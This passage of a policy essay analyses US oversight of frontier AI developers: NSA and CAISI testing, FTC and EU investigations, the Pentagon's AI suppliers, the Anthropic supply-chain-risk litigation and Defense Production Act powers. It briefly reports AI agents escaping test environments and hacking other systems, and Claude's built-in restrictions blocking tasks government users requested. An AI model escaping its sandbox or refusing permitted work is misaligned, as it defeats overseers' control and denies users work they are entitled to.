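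The order does not authorize licensing or preclearance, and it sets no penalty for staying out of its scheme. Trump had pulled an earlier draft on May 21, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese rivals. That draft would have asked for up to 90 days of access, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's briefing *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lawyers at another firm, warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a company outside the scheme may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. That warning matters less to a developer that sells only to the public than to a defense contractor.

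Outsiders know little about how the scheme works. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials finished the framework by the August deadline but would not publish it, although only the tests and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes a September lawsuit over the framework and criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects to accepting what AI produces on "institutional faith rather than verifiable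 evidence".

Unlike SHAMROCK, this scheme operates under an order Trump published, and the companies hand over their own product rather than their customers' messages. But the NSA is again dealing privately with companies it does not name. Because part of its work is breaking into foreign computers, it may want to use a model that excels at finding security flaws, even though such a model also endangers American hospitals. The agency may therefore be slow to warn software makers about flaws it can use. The order does create a clearinghouse under the Treasury Department to find such flaws and distribute repairs, which should help.

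The government also has less expertise of its own in frontier models than it had in shipbuilding, where the Navy employed engineers who understood submarines as well as the yards did. Many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. CAISI hired one such person, Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, as its director, but he reportedly lost the job after four days.

Government testing will therefore probably grow while the public learns little from it. A published CAISI or NSA report on a Pentagon supplier's new model would refute this prediction if it described a fault serious enough to make the company delay or change the model. CAISI, under its old name, came close in late 2024 when it published its tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model.

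### Regulators with no contract at stake

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

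By then OpenAI was supplying the Pentagon's classified networks, while Anthropic was fighting its exclusion from defense work. The FTC pursued both, so a defense contract did not keep investigators away. That is only mild evidence against the view that designation shields companies, because in the AT&T cases the Pentagon intervened over the remedy, not the initial investigation. The FTC has previously made companies delete algorithms built from improperly collected data. If it sought such an order against a model the military was using, defense officials would have much the same reason to object as they had when prosecutors tried to separate AT&T from its missile factories. The FTC will probably impose fines and disclosure rules on Pentagon suppliers but leave their models in place. An order to withdraw or retrain a model in military use, issued over the Pentagon's objections, would disprove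 this prediction.

The Pentagon has less influence over the European Commission. Reuters reported on December 4, 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the EU law's research exemption covers these tests.

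The EU's AI Act also exempts AI systems that companies sell, or governments use, exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A targeting program built for one army falls outside the Act, but if a police force later adopts it, the Act applies to the police use. The Act still covers a general model's civilian uses, even if armies also use the model. An American developer therefore cannot escape European rules by signing a Pentagon contract, though a separate version made only for armies could be exempt. The Commission's cases should go ahead however Washington classifies these companies. This prediction would be wrong if the Commission dropped a case after American officials cited national security.

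American states are more exposed to federal pressure. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. California's law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. In June 2026, according to Pillsbury, members of both parties circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws, and the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Neither effort depends on the companies' defense work.

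| Body | What it examines | What the public learns | What it can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partner agencies | Hacking ability before release | Almost nothing so far | Nothing under the June order |
| CAISI | Capabilities and security, before and after release | Whatever it chooses to publish | Nothing |
| Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive practices | The complaint or settlement, if there is one | Binding orders, by agreement or after litigation |
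| European Commission | General-purpose models sold in the EU | Its formal decisions | Fines and limits on sales |
| California | Safety plans and serious incidents | The developers' published plans | Penalties through the courts |

The agencies closest to the military can see the most but have the least power to compel developers. At Electric Boat, by contrast, the customer could withhold payment and orders. The DPA could change this. A developer obeying an order under the Act would have a defense against penalties for what resulted, so if the Pentagon demanded immediate delivery of a model and a state demanded a delay, the company could cite the federal order in its defense. State laws should otherwise remain in force until Congress overrides them. A ruling that a defense contract alone exempts a developer from a state's AI law would disprove this prediction.

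### Eight suppliers, fewer model makers

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies had agreed to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* names them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Until then, Anthropic was the only one of the department's main AI partners with models in classified work, through the data firm Palantir. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

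The list overstates the choice of models. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, while Oracle mainly rents out computing and Nvidia mainly sells chips. Some of them also make models, but the clearest sources of competing models are OpenAI, Google, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Those four still offer more choice than there is in nuclear submarines, which only two yards can build.

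Security clearance could reduce the number of competing suppliers over time. Anthropic's vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months, long enough for rivals to replace their best models more than once. The clearance belongs to the company rather than to a particular model, so an established supplier goes through this vetting once, while every newcomer has to wait. A company can get around the wait by working through a cleared partner, as Anthropic did to reach classified users, and the list already includes Reflection, a young company. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies already had full authorization, so some may have signed long before they can deliver.

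Reflection also matters as a source of open-source models, which Michael said the department wanted alongside proprietary ones. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, any cleared contractor can run it. The military can then keep using the model if the developer leaves, which gives it some of the protection it got from the second-source rule for chips. But under that rule a rival also learned how to make the chip, and no one can learn how to train the next model from published weights.

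Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that having several models would let users compare answers, accuracy and speed, and would guard against dependence on one vendor. The suppliers compete on those qualities but much less on the conditions they set for use. All eight accepted lawful use as the standard, and a supplier that would not accept it had already been excluded.

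Because frontier model developers earn most of their money outside defense, the Pentagon can keep several as suppliers without dividing up orders to keep each one in business, as it must with submarine yards. Classified work should therefore remain spread across more companies than in shipbuilding, and newcomers should enter slowly. This prediction would be wrong if the Pentagon had authorized only one or two developers' models for its most sensitive networks by the end of 2028.

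### The Anthropic dispute

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not check whether the military followed these limits because it could not see how the military used Claude. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, accepted the limits, granted clearance, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

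That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. When he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or might use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the limits.

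Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. He signed the formal papers on March 3, under two laws. The next morning Michael, who had written the memo calling Anthropic a hostile company, emailed Amodei about the contract wording: "I think we are very close here."

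The Pentagon's central reason was that elected leaders and the officers under them, not a supplier, should decide how to fight within the law. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting that officials call the company for permission if they needed an exception, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during an operation. He argued that models are hard to inspect and that the company could disable or alter one in the middle of a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, argues more broadly that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system leaves commanders uncertain.

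Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI can be used to watch Americans in ways that existing law did not anticipate, so requiring that use be "lawful" gave too little protection. It denied wanting a say in operations, told the Pentagon it had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

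Most of the revenue Anthropic risked losing came from customers other than the Pentagon. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least twenty times as much. Anthropic had reason to give a high estimate, but more than a hundred business customers did contact it with worries. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had civilian revenue, but the government could punish the refusal by putting that revenue at risk.

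### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because each law has its own route for appeals. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked all the measures before her. The federal appeals court in Washington, which was considering the other label, declined on April 8 to suspend it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering in military supply during an active conflict.

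On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that officials had punished the company for criticizing them in public. They had raised no supply chain concern while the limits were in force and the talks were private, and Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties a day after Amodei's statement. She also found that the company should have had notice and a chance to respond. The law at issue concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, and the government had offered little evidence that Anthropic would. By then the government's lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could reach into deployed copies of Claude, and they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic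 blacklist* (2026).

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers anyone who may "manipulate" a system so as to "deny" or disrupt its operation. The majority decided that neither word requires bad intent, so it judged Anthropic by its actions rather than its motives, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA is a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court.

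The majority also read the facts differently. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and the court found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The court did not see the action as punishment for Anthropic's views on regulation. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down unexpectedly during operations (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). He wrote that it was up to the President and the Secretary to balance that danger against others.

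Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop people who subvert systems by deception. She warned that on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly faults the court for relying on a dictionary even though Congress had explained which threats it meant.

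The two rulings conflict partly because one statute requires an adversary and the other does not, but the courts also gave opposite answers to much the same question about motive. A deployed copy of Claude does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, so there is little basis for fearing sabotage in mid-battle. But Anthropic decides how to train the next version, and although the Pentagon tests each version before using it, a test can miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. The worry about new versions is reasonable, but it applies to every developer, including the eight that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

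Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

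If the ruling stands, developers have a strong reason to leave binding limits out of military contracts. They may also keep their disagreements private. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* raises that possibility for contractors generally. Limits on lawful military use would then probably have to come from Congress, the courts or the Pentagon itself. This prediction would be wrong if the Pentagon accepted an enforceable limit stricter than the law in a new contract, and Michael's March 4 email suggests that some compromise was within reach.

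### Could the government compel a developer?

Hegseth never carried out the DPA threat, so no court has ruled on it. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) analyzed the threat the day after the February meeting. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the government had a reasonable argument on one of its possible demands, though he later filed a brief on Anthropic's side.

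Nobody disputes that a priority order can put the Pentagon first in line for a product the company already sells. The harder question is how far the Act lets the President dictate the terms of a sale, especially through the rarely used allocation power, which lets him set whatever conditions he thinks necessary.

If the Pentagon demanded the existing Claude without the usage terms, it would argue that the model is the same product and only the conditions of sale have changed. Anthropic would answer that its limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. The regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale", but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government on this question, though he agrees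 with another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, that neither side is sure to win.

A demand to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and by default a company may refuse an order for something it does not supply. Judges have also grown wary of agencies that claim vast powers under vague laws. The government could reply that the DPA's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a magistrate judge in New York refused to order. The FBI relied on a much weaker statute than the DPA, so the comparison is of limited help to Anthropic. If choices about training count as speech, forced retraining would also raise a First Amendment question that the courts have not settled.

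A priority order for steel requires a mill to supply a product it already makes, not to invent a new alloy. The more a demand on an AI developer goes beyond supplying an existing product, the closer the president comes to Truman's position in the steel seizure, when he acted without clear permission from Congress. Compulsion would also weaken accountability, because a developer that supplied its model under a Defense Production Act order could use the Act's liability shield if sued over the results.

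Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behavior. The threat did not change Anthropic's behavior, but the company had money from civilian customers and was willing to sue. A smaller developer might have given way. Officials will most likely mention the Act often but rarely use it against a developer. If the government formally ordered an unwilling developer to supply a model and the developer delivered it, that would show that the power itself matters more than the threat.

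### Pausing, withdrawing and failing

Anthropic tried to keep two conditions on the use of its model. A developer might want to go further and stop altogether, because it had run out of money or thought its next model was dangerous.

Pausing training would be the easiest of these steps. No federal law requires a company to train a new model, and the DPA is weakest when the government orders a product that does not yet exist. The military would still have its copies of the current model. A developer that had promised new versions by contract might owe damages, and it would lose ground to competitors. To avoid losing ground, developers might pause together, but they would risk an antitrust suit unless the government sponsored their agreement under section 708 of the DPA. Designation could therefore help a joint pause, but only if officials wanted one. A single company should be able to pause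 without legal penalty. This prediction would be wrong if officials used a DPA order or a supply chain label to punish a developer for pausing.

Withdrawing a model already in use is harder. A developer can cut off its public customers in a day by removing the model from its own servers, but it cannot reach the copy on a classified network. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in the version of Claude that the Pentagon uses, it could warn officials and offer a replacement, but they would decide whether to stop using it. Electric Boat could threaten to stop work because it held 15 unfinished submarines, whereas a developer gives up most of that power when it delivers the model and controls only what it supplies next. Officials may also want time to replace the model, as Trump and Hegseth did when they demanded up to six more months of service from a company they had just called a risk.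 Military withdrawals will therefore probably take months. If the Pentagon switched off a model within days at its developer's request, for safety reasons, that would be evidence that a recall can work.

How much the government would do to stop a developer from failing depends on how easily it could replace the developer's model. Several companies make comparable models, and a buyer could acquire a failed company's weights. But a lead in one skill can make a company hard to replace for a while. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and offered it to selected partners for defense against hackers. According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it weeks after the department declared the company a risk. Lin's injunction was in force by then, so the NSA was not necessarily defying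 the ban, but it evidently still wanted the model.

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing needed for AI infrastructure, then said she had not meant that OpenAI was seeking such help. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the country had at least five major developers and others would replace one that failed. His argument, like the Pentagon's confidence that it could replace Anthropic, depends on there being several developers, and it weakens if mergers or bankruptcies leave only one or two. Sitaraman and Pascal prefer that the government build its own AI systems, which would make it less dependent on any company and give it the expertise it now lacks.

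The government's stake in Intel is the closest precedent for a rescue, but Intel's factories are much harder to replace than one developer's models. As long as at least three developers supply the classified networks, the government will probably let one fail and arrange the sale of its models and contracts, and it will closely review any foreign buyer. It is more likely to help the data centers and chip plants that all the developers share. This prediction would be wrong if the government gave a failing developer a loan guarantee or emergency contract, or bought its shares, while two rivals could do the same work.
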